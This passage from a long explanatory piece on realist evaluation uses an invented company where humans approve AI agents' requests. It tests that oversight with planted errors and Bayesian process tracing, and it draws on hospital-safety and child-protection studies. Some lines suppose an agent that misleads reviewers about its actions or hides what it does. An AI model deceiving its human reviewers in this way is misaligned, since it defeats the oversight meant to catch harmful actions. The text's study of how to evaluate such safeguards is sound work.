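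| Outcome | Far fewer harmful actions | Almost no change | More faulty requests, which offset some or all of what reviewers catch |
| Time per decision | Longer for complicated requests | A few seconds, whatever the request | Owners spend less time testing instructions; reviewers' times may not change |
| Reversal rate | High | Low | High or low, since the change is in the owners |
| Interviews | Reviewers can describe a request they stopped, and why | Reviewers remember few requests and say the agents are usually right | Owners say that catching mistakes is the reviewer's job |
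| Result that would count against it | Reviewers with short queues miss most planted errors | Reviewers with long queues catch most planted errors | Faulty requests increase just as much where owners still take the blame |

Reviewers and owners can respond to the rule differently at the same time, so delegation may occur alongside either of the other two. An evaluator who studied only the reviewers would miss the delegation.

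### Choosing cases that would separate them

Suppose the evaluator compared the company's best-run team, where queues are short and owners answer for mistakes, with its worst, where queues are long and reviewers take the blame. If the rule worked in the best team and failed in the worst, routine approval and delegation would explain the failure equally well. The evaluator therefore looks for two more teams, one with long queues whose owners still answer for mistakes, and one with short queues where reviewers take the blame. Routine approval should occur without delegation in the first, and delegation without routine approval in the second.

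Published evaluations often don't use the theory to decide whom to interview. *Methods in realist evaluation* (Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo, 2022) reviewed 166 evaluations and found that 111 had chosen their interviewees deliberately, usually for their role in the program or to get a range of views. Only six of the 111 gave a reason based on the theory.

### Collecting the traces

The evaluator plants 40 errors in each of the four teams and takes each team's decision times from the system's log. An auditor also checks a sample of ordinary requests from before and after the rule began to see how many were faulty.

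| Team | Queue | Who answers for mistakes | Median time per decision | Planted errors reversed | Faulty requests per 1,000 before the rule | Faulty requests per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | Owner | 95 seconds | 32 of 40 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Short | Reviewer | 90 seconds | 30 of 40 | 10 | 20 |
| C | Long | Owner | 7 seconds | 8 of 40 | 10 | 10 |
| D | Long | Reviewer | 8 seconds | 24 of 40 | 10 | 20 |

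Before the rule, every faulty request went through, so each team had 10 harmful actions per 1,000 requests. If reviewers catch real faults at the same rate as planted ones, the figures with the rule are

Team A: 10 × (1 − 0.80) = 2

Team B: 20 × (1 − 0.75) = 5

Team C: 10 × (1 − 0.20) = 8

Team D: 20 × (1 − 0.60) = 8

Team B's reviewers are nearly as good as Team A's, but they achieve much less because the owners now send them twice as many faulty requests. All four teams use the same agents, so a change in the agents would not explain why faults doubled only in the teams that blame the reviewer. This supports delegation as the explanation. Team C's results fit routine approval, and Team A's fit careful checking. Team D's results do not fit, because its reviewers spend a median of eight seconds on a request and still catch 60 percent of the planted errors. The figures do not show how they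 do this, so the evaluator has to ask the reviewers.

### The realist interview

In an interview, a realist evaluator sets out the theory and asks the respondent to correct it. Pawson and Tilley call this a teacher-learner cycle, since the evaluator first teaches the respondent the theory and the respondent then teaches the evaluator where it is wrong. Textbooks on interviewing often tell researchers to hide what they know, and one recommends playing the "amiable incompetent". Manzano (2016), in *The craft of interviewing in realist evaluation*, explains why realist evaluators share their theory instead.

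Manzano gives an example from her study of a policy that used fines to speed up hospital discharges. She told a discharge nurse that, according to one theory, the policy was sending people into care homes too soon, and asked about a particular patient. The nurse agreed that he could have managed at home with several visits a day, but said he had been in hospital so long that he was scared of being alone. The theory was about pressure on staff, and the nurse's answer added the patient's fear as another part of the explanation.

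An evaluator's questions change as the theory develops. Manzano suggests starting with managers and others who know the program well, and asking open questions about where it works and for whom. Later interviews test particular points, often by describing a case from elsewhere ("they had this problem in London; have you seen it here?"). In the final interviews, the evaluator goes over the few configurations that remain. Respondents also know different things. Frontline staff have seen a program succeed and fail with many people, while a patient or client can mainly say how it affected their own decisions.

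An interviewer who presents a theory to respondents risks leading them to agree with it. *Using the realist interview approach to maintain theoretical awareness in realist studies* (Mukumbang, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in an evaluation of clubs for HIV patients in South Africa's Western Cape. Members collected their medicine quickly and met others in the same position, but could lose their place if they missed an appointment. The researchers theorised that members kept taking their medicine either because the group encouraged them or because they feared going back to the long waits at the clinic. In pilot interviews, respondents tended to agree with whatever the interviewer suggested. The researchers then began asking for examples of when the club had worked as they had theorised and when it had not.

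An interviewer explained both theories to a club nurse, who answered that the truth was "a combination of your theories". The program's designers and managers later came to the same view, reasoning that patients differ. They may well be right, but a combined theory is hard to refute unless it specifies which patients respond to encouragement and which to rules.

Bernheim and colleagues found in 2025 that the direct approach worked only with people confident enough to disagree with a researcher. Parents whom officials suspect of failing to protect a child may lack that confidence, so the team asked mostly open questions. The interview guide for parents first asked how they had heard about the family conference and why they had accepted it, and only then presented the researchers' idea. This order gives the evaluator the parent's own account before the theory can influence it.

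Reviewers at the invented company have a reason to claim that they check everything, particularly if their managers will read the results. The evaluator can start by asking about a review in the log ("this one took you six seconds; what did you look at?"), then describe all three configurations as other people's suggestions and ask for an example that contradicts each. An interview account is stronger evidence when it matches the log and how the reviewer handled the planted errors.

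Watching people work can also reveal what an interview would not. Manzano's field notes describe a hospital patient who first learned from her, one morning, that an ambulance transfer was booked for the next morning. Manzano had known about it for three days. When she left the ward early that afternoon, staff had still not come to discuss it with the patient. Even so, Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo found that about a third of realist evaluations relied on interviews alone. Only 28 of the 161 evaluations that used interviews used realist interviews.

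### Reasoning back to a mechanism

Realist evaluators call reasoning back from a pattern of results to whatever must have produced it "retroduction". At the company, Team D's results need explaining. Its reviewers take the blame for mistakes, so fear may keep them alert despite the queue. But one of them tells the evaluator that the team keeps a list of suppliers and record types that have caused trouble before. The reviewers check anything on the list and approve the rest unread.

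These explanations lead to different predictions. Frightened reviewers would take some care over every request and catch unfamiliar errors too. Reviewers who rely on a list would make a few long checks among many very short ones, and would miss any error not on it. In the log, one decision in ten takes more than two minutes and most of the others take under ten seconds. The evaluator then plants 20 errors of kinds not on the list, and the reviewers reverse two. Reliance on the list explains Team D's decisions much better than fear does.

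The evaluator's revised theory is that long queues lead reviewers to approve any request they have no particular reason to suspect. The second round of planted errors supports this theory, because the evaluator predicted the result before seeing it.

The last step is to state where the theory should hold. The rule should do the most good where queues are short and owners still answer for their agents' mistakes. Where queues are long, it should stop few new kinds of error, but it should still stop familiar ones if reviewers know what to look for. The evaluator should also say what the study did not cover. The planted errors were ordinary mistakes in plain view, so the results do not show how well reviewers would do against an agent that misled them about its actions. Louart and colleagues call a theory of this scope "middle range", meaning it is general enough to apply to other programs of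 the same type but still tied to particular contexts.

### A theory revised in practice

Real revisions are less tidy, as in one of the nine statements from the Exeter and Cardiff study. It was that if practitioners put aside their assumptions, take an interest in the family's view and show trust by working openly with them, they will be able to explain the benefits of a family conference, and the family will see the point and be more willing to accept one.

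The researchers marked each relevant passage in their interviews and notes as supporting, refining or challenging a statement, or as connecting it to another statement. Their guide to this work includes an invented example of a challenge, in which a parent likes the coordinator but refuses the offer because she does not want anyone to know what she is going through. The context that matters might then be the parent's willingness to involve other people, regardless of the practitioner's attitude. The team discussed proposed changes at 15 theory meetings, each at least two hours long, and also asked whether any statement went too far beyond the evidence.

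*Family-Led Decision-Making Meetings as an Alternative to Initial Child Protection Conferences* (Bernheim, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) reports the final theory. Its short form is now that if practitioners have the opportunity during preparation to show that they are willing to work differently, families are more willing to work with them. The context is now an opportunity, which a local authority can provide by allowing time for preparation. The outcome has changed from accepting the offer to working together.

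The study was poorly placed to explain why families accepted a conference, because it included no family that had turned one down. The authorities offered a conference to 15 families, and 12 accepted. Four of the 12 agreed to take part in the research, and three of those went on to have a conference. The researchers held 27 interviews with 15 people and observed 31 meetings.

The 2025 paper also includes an interview passage that shows how much depends on the researchers' judgment. The interviewer asked a parent whether the social worker had explained the possible benefits. She said the social worker had explained everything, but added that "we didn't know the benefits until we come up with the plan". She then named avoiding the child protection process and having her family's support as benefits. The researchers marked the passage as support for a statement about practitioners showing trust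 in families, and noted that understanding these benefits had informed her decision. Her words fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that she agreed in order to avoid the usual conference. The researchers recorded their reasons for each coding decision so that colleagues could challenge them.

As the study went on, the team marked more passages as supporting the theory and fewer as refining it. They took this to mean that their statements had become clearer. But researchers who had grown attached to their theory would see the same trend, and with so few families, they were unlikely to find a case that contradicted the theory.

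### What it costs and what it delivers

All this takes time. The advisory group for the Exeter and Cardiff study met from July 2022 to June 2024. Manzano's hospital study followed only 14 patients, but it took 39 interviews, 73 observations and 93 other contacts such as phone calls. Rees, Davis and colleagues held 53 interviews to evaluate a half-day workshop for supervisors (*A roadmap to realist interviews in health professions education research*, 2024). Government evaluations can run for years. The *FFC Pathfinder Implementation and Process Evaluation interim report* (2026) covers the first fieldwork in a phase that runs from 2025 to 2029 in five areas of England.

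Access can be harder to get than money. Manzano lost possible participants when hospitals moved them to other wards or discharged them without notice, or when they died. The invented company would have to let an outsider read its logs, put faulty requests into a working system and talk to staff without their managers present. The evaluator also needs to know the work well enough to propose a plausible theory and to notice when an answer contradicts it. Louart and colleagues add that the method is difficult to master, few courses teach it, and many funders and ethics committees do not know what to expect from it.

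The Exeter and Cardiff study will not give those funders an effect size. It offers nine statements about how to make family conferences work, such as telling families about the concerns before the meeting, in terms they understand, so that they can listen without becoming defensive. *Impact of Family Group Conference referrals at pre-proceedings stage on child outcomes*, a randomized trial, tested conferences at a later stage, when a case may be heading for court. A year on, 36.2 percent of children in the referred families were in care, compared with 44.8 percent of the others, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. A local authority deciding whether to pay for family conferences would learn more from a trial, but one that already runs them would get more use from the nine statements, provided they are right.

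The company's directors would not get an estimate of the average effect either, because the evaluator chose the four teams for their differences. But they would have good reason to hold owners responsible for their agents' mistakes again. If faulty requests in Team B then fell back to 10 per 1,000 and its reviewers still caught three-quarters of them, harmful actions there would fall from 5 per 1,000 to 2.5 without adding reviewers.

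## How the evidence is judged and what critics say

The directors of the invented company have to take much of the evaluation on trust. The evaluator chose the four teams, wrote the theory, decided which interview remarks supported it and revised it when Team D did not fit. Someone reading a report of a trial can at least check the sample size and the confidence interval. Realist evaluators have drawn up their own standards for this work and borrowed some tests from political science, but critics doubt that these are enough.

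### What a report must disclose

Wong, Westhorp and colleagues (2016), in *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations*, list 20 items for a report to include. They chose the items by asking 35 people from 27 organizations to rate possible ones over three rounds. Many of the items, such as the setting, the methods and the source of funding, would belong in any good report, but others are specific to realist evaluation. Evaluators should state their initial program theory and explain how their interviewees and data helped to develop, support, refute or refine it. They should label what they treat as context, mechanism and outcome in each configuration. They should also break the outcomes down by group and context, explain the differences, and avoid recommending a program for everyone if it worked only for some people.

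This kind of disclosure can expose a study's weaknesses. The Exeter and Cardiff researchers reported who took part, so readers can tell that the study included no family that had refused a conference. To show how to discuss limitations, Wong and colleagues quote a Canadian evaluation of an addiction program for urban Aboriginal people. Its researchers admitted that participants had rarely disagreed with the proposed theory and might have been going along with the interviewer.

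But an evaluator could report all 20 items and still have the wrong theory. Wong and colleagues write that it is "impossible to be prescriptive" about how to do a realist evaluation, because evaluators often have to make judgments and inferences. They ask evaluators to give enough detail for readers to judge the reasoning. They do not say how many interviews it takes to support a configuration, or how much contrary evidence should lead an evaluator to reject one. When they published the standards, they had not yet tested whether using them improved reports.

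### Choosing evidence for a realist review

A realist review synthesizes existing studies by testing a program theory against them instead of pooling their effect sizes. Dada, Dalkin and colleagues (2023) explain the three criteria that reviewers use to choose their sources in *Applying and reporting relevance, richness and rigour in realist evidence appraisals*. A source is relevant if it can help to build or test the theory. It is rich if it explains how the intervention should work, or describes the setting well enough for a reader to tell what happened and whether it might happen elsewhere. For rigor, the data should be trustworthy, and the theory should explain them, make few assumptions and agree with other credible theories.

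Most systematic reviewers rank randomized trials above interviews and expert opinion. Realist reviewers reject this ranking because a trial can establish a pattern that only interviews explain. They also judge the particular piece of data they want to use rather than the whole study. One member of Dada's team describes including a blog by someone who had lived with pain for 20 years and wanted Britain's health service to improve. She thought the writer was biased but worth hearing, so she looked for other sources that might support or contradict the blog.

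All three criteria depend heavily on the reviewer. Someone who judges relevance by the theory can leave out studies that contradict it without noticing. A coherent theory can also be false. The idea that cameras cut crime by getting thieves arrested is simple and agrees with common sense, but the cameras at Lewisham led to no arrests. Reviewers therefore need to show how they applied the criteria, and often they don't. Dada and colleagues examined 73 realist reviews of health systems from 2021:

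| Criterion | Reviews that said they applied it | Reviews that explained how |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 91% | 91% |
| Richness | 45% | 18% |
| Rigor | 78% | 38% |

Dada and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether realist reviewers should use existing quality checklists, and printed the arguments on both sides.

Crime researchers have a more structured scheme called EMMIE, which Shane Johnson, Nick Tilley and Kate Bowers proposed in 2015 for rating reviews of crime prevention. Reviewers separately rate the evidence on an intervention's effect, the mechanisms behind it, the moderators that change it, what implementation involves, and the cost (the final E stands for economics). Excellent trials of car park cameras might score well on effect but badly on mechanism if nobody had recorded why thieves stayed away. The evaluation of the four teams would score well on mechanism but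 badly on effect and cost.

*Understanding the challenges of medicine optimisation among older people*, a 2025 plan for a realist review, mentions EMMIE but adopts relevance, rigor and richness as its criteria because they allow more flexibility. That flexibility is useful when the evidence is a mix of interviews, surveys and reports. EMMIE has the advantage that readers can see at once which of its five questions nobody has answered.

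### How far one finding should move belief

An evaluator who follows all these rules still has to decide how much a finding should change anyone's mind. One way to do this is process tracing, which tests an explanation of a single case by asking what traces the explanation would leave. Political scientists have used it for decades, according to *Process tracing for program evaluation*, and evaluators later took it up. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), a guide to methods for British government evaluators, cites a study that used process tracing to test whether a civil society campaign had influenced health policy in Ghana.

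Suppose the company had let the evaluator study only Team B, where managers blame the reviewer for mistakes. The theory is that owners have become careless because they count on the reviewer. Before looking at any evidence, the evaluator gives it a probability of 0.5 (the prior). Let p be the probability of finding some piece of evidence if the theory is true, and q the probability of finding it if the theory is false. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability once the evaluator has found the evidence:

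new probability = (prior × p) / (prior × p + (1 − prior) × q)

If the evidence is missing, 1 − p and 1 − q take the place of p and q.

The evaluator first checks whether faulty requests rose after the rule began. If owners became careless, a rise is almost certain, so p is 0.95. But faults might also rise because of a busy season or a batch of new suppliers, so q is 0.5. The results are

Faults rose: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.725 ≈ 0.66

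Faults did not rise: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.275 ≈ 0.09

Evaluators call this a hoop test because a theory has to pass it to remain viable. A rise in faults supports the theory only slightly, but if faults don't rise, the theory is almost ruled out.

Next the evaluator searches the owners' messages for one that tells a colleague not to bother testing the instructions, since the reviewer will catch any mistake. Few people would write that down even if they thought it, so p is only 0.30. Hardly anyone would write it if the theory were false, so q is 0.02. Finding such a message gives

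(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.15 / 0.16 ≈ 0.94

This is a smoking gun test. Failing to find a message lowers the probability only to about 0.42, because careless owners might easily have left none. Evidence that is nearly as likely under either explanation is a "straw in the wind". One example might be an owner who seems, when interviewed, to be relaxed about mistakes.

| Test | p | q | Probability if found | Probability if missing |
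|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

If the evaluator finds both the rise and the message, and the two are independent, the probability reaches about 0.97. Three owners who repeat the same office gossip, for example, do not provide three independent pieces of evidence.

The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on probabilities that evaluators have to judge. HM Treasury allows them to take these from data, simulations or people's opinions, and warns that the method is only as rigorous as the probabilities. The result is particularly sensitive to q. If owners were already making excuses like this before the rule, and the evaluator should have set q at 0.15, the same message would raise the probability only to 0.67. Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating*, a note from a consultancy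 that has used the technique, recommends fixing p and q before collecting evidence, so that evaluators can't adjust them to fit what they find. Using figures also makes it easier for a skeptical colleague to challenge the judgment, because whether q should be 0.02 or 0.15 is easier to argue about than whether a message is "compelling".

### What the British government advises

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (latest edition May 2026), the main evaluation guidance for British government departments, treats realist evaluation as a legitimate way to study impact. According to the guidance, the method can identify causal mechanisms and inform judgments of impact where no comparison is feasible. The guidance also lists drawbacks: the method is expensive, its results are often hard to communicate, and it seldom yields a quantitative effect size. Methods of this type can show whether an intervention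 moved an outcome in the intended direction, but not precisely how far.

The government has separate advice for AI. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, tells evaluators to explore experiments first and to rule out those that are not feasible or appropriate. Experiments come first because software lets a department control who gets an AI system and when, so it can randomly choose who has access, who gets access early, or whom it encourages to use the system. The guidance recommends considering theory-based methods, including realist evaluation, when AI enters a complex system or arrives along with other changes, when nobody is sure what outcomes to expect, or when it matters how and for whom the AI works. Evaluators can also combine these methods with an experiment.

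This guidance covers government uses of AI, such as a chatbot or a system that helps check grant applications, but not technical benchmarks. Its advice suits a rule about human approval well, because a company that can switch the approval screen on for some teams and off for others has little excuse not to randomize. The advice is harder to apply to a law that covers every developer, or to a training method that a developer uses on a single flagship model.

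### Objections to the method

Researchers often disagree about what is context and what is mechanism. *Is realist evaluation keeping its promise?* (Marchal, Van Belle and colleagues, 2012) reviewed published studies of health systems and found disagreement about what a mechanism is and how it differs from an essential condition in the context. Dalkin and colleagues later tried to clear this up by separating resources from reasoning, but similar coding problems appear in the realist review of AI governance.

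Realists reply that a label describes something's role in one configuration. Wong and colleagues quote a study of community research partnerships that treated trust as context, mechanism and outcome at different times. This is reasonable, since trust that partners earn in one year becomes a condition of their work in the next. But the choice of label can change the advice. Suppose that caseworkers who distrust an AI system catch more of its errors. If distrust is part of the context, the approval rule will help only offices that already have skeptical staff. If the rule creates distrust by making people read the system's reasons, it could help any office. An evaluator can tell which is true by measuring distrust before the rule takes effect. Under the RAMESES II standards, evaluators should report disagreements where relevant, but the standards do not call for reporting how often two coders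 agreed when working separately.

A more serious charge is that explanations fitted after the event can explain anything. Suppose an evaluator compares four sites, two of which succeeded, and records ten yes-or-no features of each. If every feature is a coin toss that has nothing to do with success, the chance that a given one lines up perfectly with the results, in either direction, is 2 in 16. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

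1 − (7/8)^10 ≈ 0.74

An evaluator who looks for a feature of the context that explains why results differ between sites will usually find one. The evaluator can test the explanation by using it to predict results at new sites. A feature that matched by luck has only a 1 in 16 chance of predicting four new results correctly.

TASO's *Process tracing* similarly argues that the more an evaluator changes a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more important it is to test the new version on something else. The *Supplementary Guide* describes a scheme in which police visited every house in three isolated villages and invited people to mark their property. Burglaries fell, and the evidence tended to favor deterrence. The researcher then suggested that the window stickers announcing the scheme, rather than the marks, might have deterred burglars. This is a sensible idea, but the fall in burglaries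 cannot test it because households had both stickers and marks. It could be tested in villages with stickers but no marking.

HM Treasury advises evaluators to publish their questions, design and planned analysis before they collect any outcome data, and to explain later changes. This suits realist evaluation, whose theories are supposed to change, because readers can see which version came first. It doesn't stop an evaluator from writing a theory too vague to be contradicted. The criticism that realist theories can't be tested is therefore fair for many individual studies, but not for the method itself, whose theories are meant to be testable.

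Sam Porter argued in *Realist evaluation: an immanent critique* (2015) that the central terms of realist evaluation contradict one another. Realists speak of a context that triggers a mechanism, as if circumstances determined what people do, but they also say that programs work through people's choices. Porter thought that this obscured human agency by including it in the mechanism, and that it partly explained why researchers had trouble telling mechanism from context. Porter also objected that realist evaluators separate facts from values, and so fail to consider the concerns of the people a program affects.

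Pawson replied in 2016 that Porter had caricatured the method. The complaint about choice has a reasonable answer, since a long queue can make careless approval more likely without forcing any particular reviewer into it. Dalkin and colleagues' dimmer switch is a better analogy for this than gunpowder. The complaint about values is harder to dismiss. An evaluator could fully explain why caseworkers approve wrong refusals without ever asking what claimants think of having a machine assess them. The CMO formula leaves room for that question but doesn't prompt it.

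The last general objection is that a realist evaluation often has no counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. Bonell's and Marchal's teams disagree about whether a trial can supply one and remain realist. Some evaluators don't try to measure impact. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* describes its combined procedure as a way of "increasing our confidence" that an intervention had one. Sometimes a trial is not an option, and Britain's energy ministry used realist evaluation for a scheme to bring in companies that could adjust their electricity demand. According to the *Supplementary Guide*, a trial would not have been suitable because few companies took part and the ministry could not control which ones entered the market.

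Even so, the objection reveals a real gap, because an evaluator can identify a mechanism correctly and still overstate its benefit. Suppose reviewers stop 30 harmful payments in a year, and logs and interviews show that they do it by checking carefully. If the bank's own controls would have blocked 28 of those payments, the rule prevented only two losses, and crediting it with all 30 would overstate its benefit fifteenfold. Companies that use several layers of defense around an AI system should expect this problem, because one layer may be catching what another would have caught.

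### Three difficulties with AI safety

AI models change before most studies finish. The INCLUSIVE trial lasted three years, and few AI developers would still be using the same model after that long. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* acknowledges that an AI system may change during its evaluation, which makes it hard to say what caused a long-term result. It recommends planning early, running repeated rapid evaluations, and stating which model people used and how they used it.

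A theory about people may last longer than a measurement of one model, because overloaded reviewers will probably skim requests whichever company made the agent. But a new model can change the context. If an agent gets 1 in 50 requests wrong, a reviewer who handles 300 requests a day sees six faulty ones. If a better agent gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer sees one fault every three or four days and has far less reason to keep looking. The evaluator should therefore write the theory in terms of how often faults occur, rather than naming only the model, so that it still applies when the company replaces the model.

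Developers also control much of the evidence. A government department that evaluates its own chatbot can decide who uses it and can read the logs. An outsider who studies a developer needs its permission to do either, and the developer may choose the interviewees or insist on approving the text. Wong and colleagues ask evaluators to declare who funded the work and what role the funder played. Evaluators of AI safety measures should also say who granted access and on what terms.

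TASO distinguishes evidence that contradicts a hypothesis from evidence that nobody could obtain. Missing evidence lowers the highest probability an evaluator can justify. In the example of Team B, if the company had released the counts of faulty requests but not the owners' messages, the probability could not have risen above 0.66. This limit would be no reason to think the owners innocent. An evaluator might even be suspicious of a company that releases only the records that make it look good.

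The hardest problem is that some AI safety measures aim to prevent catastrophes that have never happened. A CMO configuration needs an outcome, and the *Supplementary Guide* warns that realist evaluation may not be appropriate where no outcome data exist. When the harm is rare, a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If each year of operation at each company carries the same independent risk, then 1,000 such years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk as high as about 3 in 1,000 per year, which is far too high for a harm that could kill millions of people. Trials and benchmarks have the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer them to realist evaluation.

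One reply is that evaluators can study near misses and intermediate outcomes instead. An evaluator could count the dangerous actions that an agent attempted and somebody stopped, or the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. This works only if the substitute moves in step with the harm, and it may not. The expected number of catastrophes per year is

near misses and other dangerous attempts per year × chance that an attempt gets past every remaining defense

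In an invented example, a company's agents make 100 dangerous attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through and causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 per year, or one a century. The company then introduces a review rule, which leads owners to write better instructions, and attempts fall to 40. But downstream engineers now trust the reviewers and drop some of their own checks, so the chance for each attempt rises to 1 in 2,000. The expected number of catastrophes doubles to 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02 per year, even though near misses have fallen by more than half. An evaluator who only counted attempts would report a success, while one who also tested the later checks could discover the increased danger.

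Counts of near misses are also flawed because they depend on people noticing and reporting them. A company that stops punishing staff for mistakes may receive more reports even as it becomes safer. Intermediate outcomes can mislead too. Someone who saw only the second-year measures from the INCLUSIVE trial might have abandoned a program that later reduced bullying.

Substitutes are more useful for finding that a safeguard fails than for showing that it works. Planted dangerous actions, for example, serve as a hoop test. If reviewers approve most of them, the company shouldn't count on those reviewers to stop a real one. Even if they catch every planted action, the company still has little idea how they would do against an agent that hides what it is doing.

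## Hospital safety procedures that worked in some places and not in others

Hospitals count infections and deaths, so people who evaluate hospital safety seldom have to rely on near misses. They still disagree about two simple procedures, one for inserting catheters and one for surgery. The first results for both were very good, but the benefits were hard to find when much larger programs elsewhere adopted the procedures. Most of the researchers did not use realist evaluation, but some recorded how staff responded.

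### Catheter infections in Michigan

A central line is a narrow tube that doctors put into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can also enter the blood through it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, cite estimates of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units, with up to 28,000 deaths. They asked units in Michigan to adopt five practices that national guidelines already recommended: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, avoiding the vein in the groin if possible, and removing lines that were no longer needed.

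Most of the program consisted of ways to get staff to follow these practices. Each unit kept the supplies on one cart and used a checklist. Colleagues were to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Units received monthly counts of their infections. The organizers also asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine, which only 13 of the 67 hospitals had included in their line kits. Six weeks later, 43 kept it in their carts.

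In the 103 units that reported data, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a line in) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A unit could record zero without having eliminated the infections, because a typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in three months. Even at a steady rate of 1.4, it would average 0.7 infections a quarter and, by chance, record none in about half of all quarters (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.50).

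The study had no comparison group, because every unit wanted to join the program and choose its own starting date. Pronovost and colleagues had baseline figures from only 55 units, and nobody checked how often doctors followed the five practices. Later studies make the effect more believable. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison in which deaths in hospital fell more in 95 of the Michigan hospitals than in 364 others in the region, though the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant. It also cites a randomized trial outside Michigan in which hospitals with the program improved faster than the general trend.

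### A theory of why it worked

Popular accounts credited the checklist. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) called this a myth and warned that hospitals might copy the program's outward form without whatever had made it work. Two of the five authors, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost, had led the program. The other three, all social scientists, interviewed them, read the original plan and looked for ideas in social theory that might explain the result.

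Much of their explanation concerns peer pressure between units. Forty units signed up at first, and others asked to join as word spread, until staying out would have looked bad. Staff from across the state met every six months at residential workshops, some with up to 500 people, and talked on regular conference calls. They heard from colleagues who had brought their rates down, and some went home with T-shirts listing all the hospitals taking part. A unit that fell behind risked losing the respect of people its staff knew.

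According to the theory, staff also came to see infections as a social problem, meaning harm that people cause and can prevent, rather than an unavoidable part of intensive care. At the workshops, organizers told the story of Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates varied between units, which made it hard to claim that hospitals were already doing all they could.

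The same figures also made units accountable. Each hospital could compare its rate with the anonymous rates of the others, and many units put up posters counting the weeks since their last infection. If a unit failed to send its figures, the organizers contacted the hospital's chief executive. If the figures still didn't arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw, but no unit withdrew.

In this account, the checklist mattered largely because it gave nurses some authority over doctors. A nurse was supposed to watch each insertion, record whether the doctor followed the steps, and stop the procedure if not. Organizers invited nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever phoned for that reason, but some found the threat of calling useful, and a few doctors phoned to complain that the program was stirring up the nurses.

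The account is detailed, and much of it comes from people who were there, but nobody studied the units while the program ran. The theory therefore rests largely on what the program's leaders remembered and what social scientists would expect. All of them knew the program had succeeded, and one success could not show which of its features mattered. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also set out to explain the average unit, without trying to identify the contexts the program needed. In realist terms, they proposed several mechanisms and an outcome but no context. They offered the theory for later programs to use and test.

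### Matching Michigan

A test soon followed in England, where the National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran a program called Matching Michigan in more than 200 intensive care units between April 2009 and March 2011. The units joined in four groups, one after another. The first group of adult units started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. By the end, the rate across 215 adult units was 1.48, which was 60 percent lower and close to Michigan's 1.4.

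Because the units joined in turn, the evaluators could see what had happened to those still waiting. With only the two figures above, they would probably have called the program a success. If the program alone had caused the fall, each new group should have started near 3.7. Instead, each started at about the rate the previous group had reached after joining. Infections that patients acquired outside intensive care, which the program did not target, fell just as fast. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, concluded that the reduction was probably part of a wider improvement across the health system.

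A background trend does not have to be steep to pass for an effect of this size. If rates fall by just under 11 percent every three months, for whatever reason, then after two years the first group's rate would be

3.7 × 0.892^8 ≈ 1.48

The comparison may understate the program's effect, however. The waiting units knew the program was coming, and some may have improved in preparation, in which case the program caused part of the trend. Units also differed a good deal in how they detected and reported infections, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025).

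Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied why the program seemed to add so little. They spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of them in the program, and interviewed 98 staff. Their study was an ethnography, in which researchers watch people at work, rather than a realist evaluation, but they compared what they saw with the mechanisms proposed for Michigan.

| Mechanism proposed for Michigan | What the researchers found in England |
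|---|---|
| Units feel pressure from their peers | Each group met for two training events; later calls and webinars drew few people, and most staff assumed that their own practice was typical |
| Staff come to see infections as a problem they can solve | Many thought they had already solved it |
| Infection figures push units to improve | Some units acted on a high rate and others dismissed it; only three of the 17 put their rates on display |
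| Nurses use the checklist to stop unsafe insertions | Eight of the 17 units understood that the checklist was for use during an insertion, and two always used it that way |

The health department had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, and many staff associated infection control with harsh central targets. The organizers promised to use the figures only for learning, but some staff still expected officials to shame them. A senior doctor complained that the program "was dumped on top of us from above". In one unit somebody crossed out the title on the program's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". The agency had chosen a prominent intensive care doctor and a prominent nurse to lead the work, but many staff still saw it as another government audit.

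Units responded in opposite ways to the same resource, their own infection rate. In the one unit that staff described as transformed, the first figures were unexpectedly high and shocked people into action. A young senior doctor there had nurses watch insertions, including his own, so that junior doctors could see the rules applied to everyone. Elsewhere, staff dismissed a high rate as bad data or took a low one as proof that they had nothing to change. Staff in five units said the program had strengthened improvements already under way, and staff in the other 11 gave it little credit.

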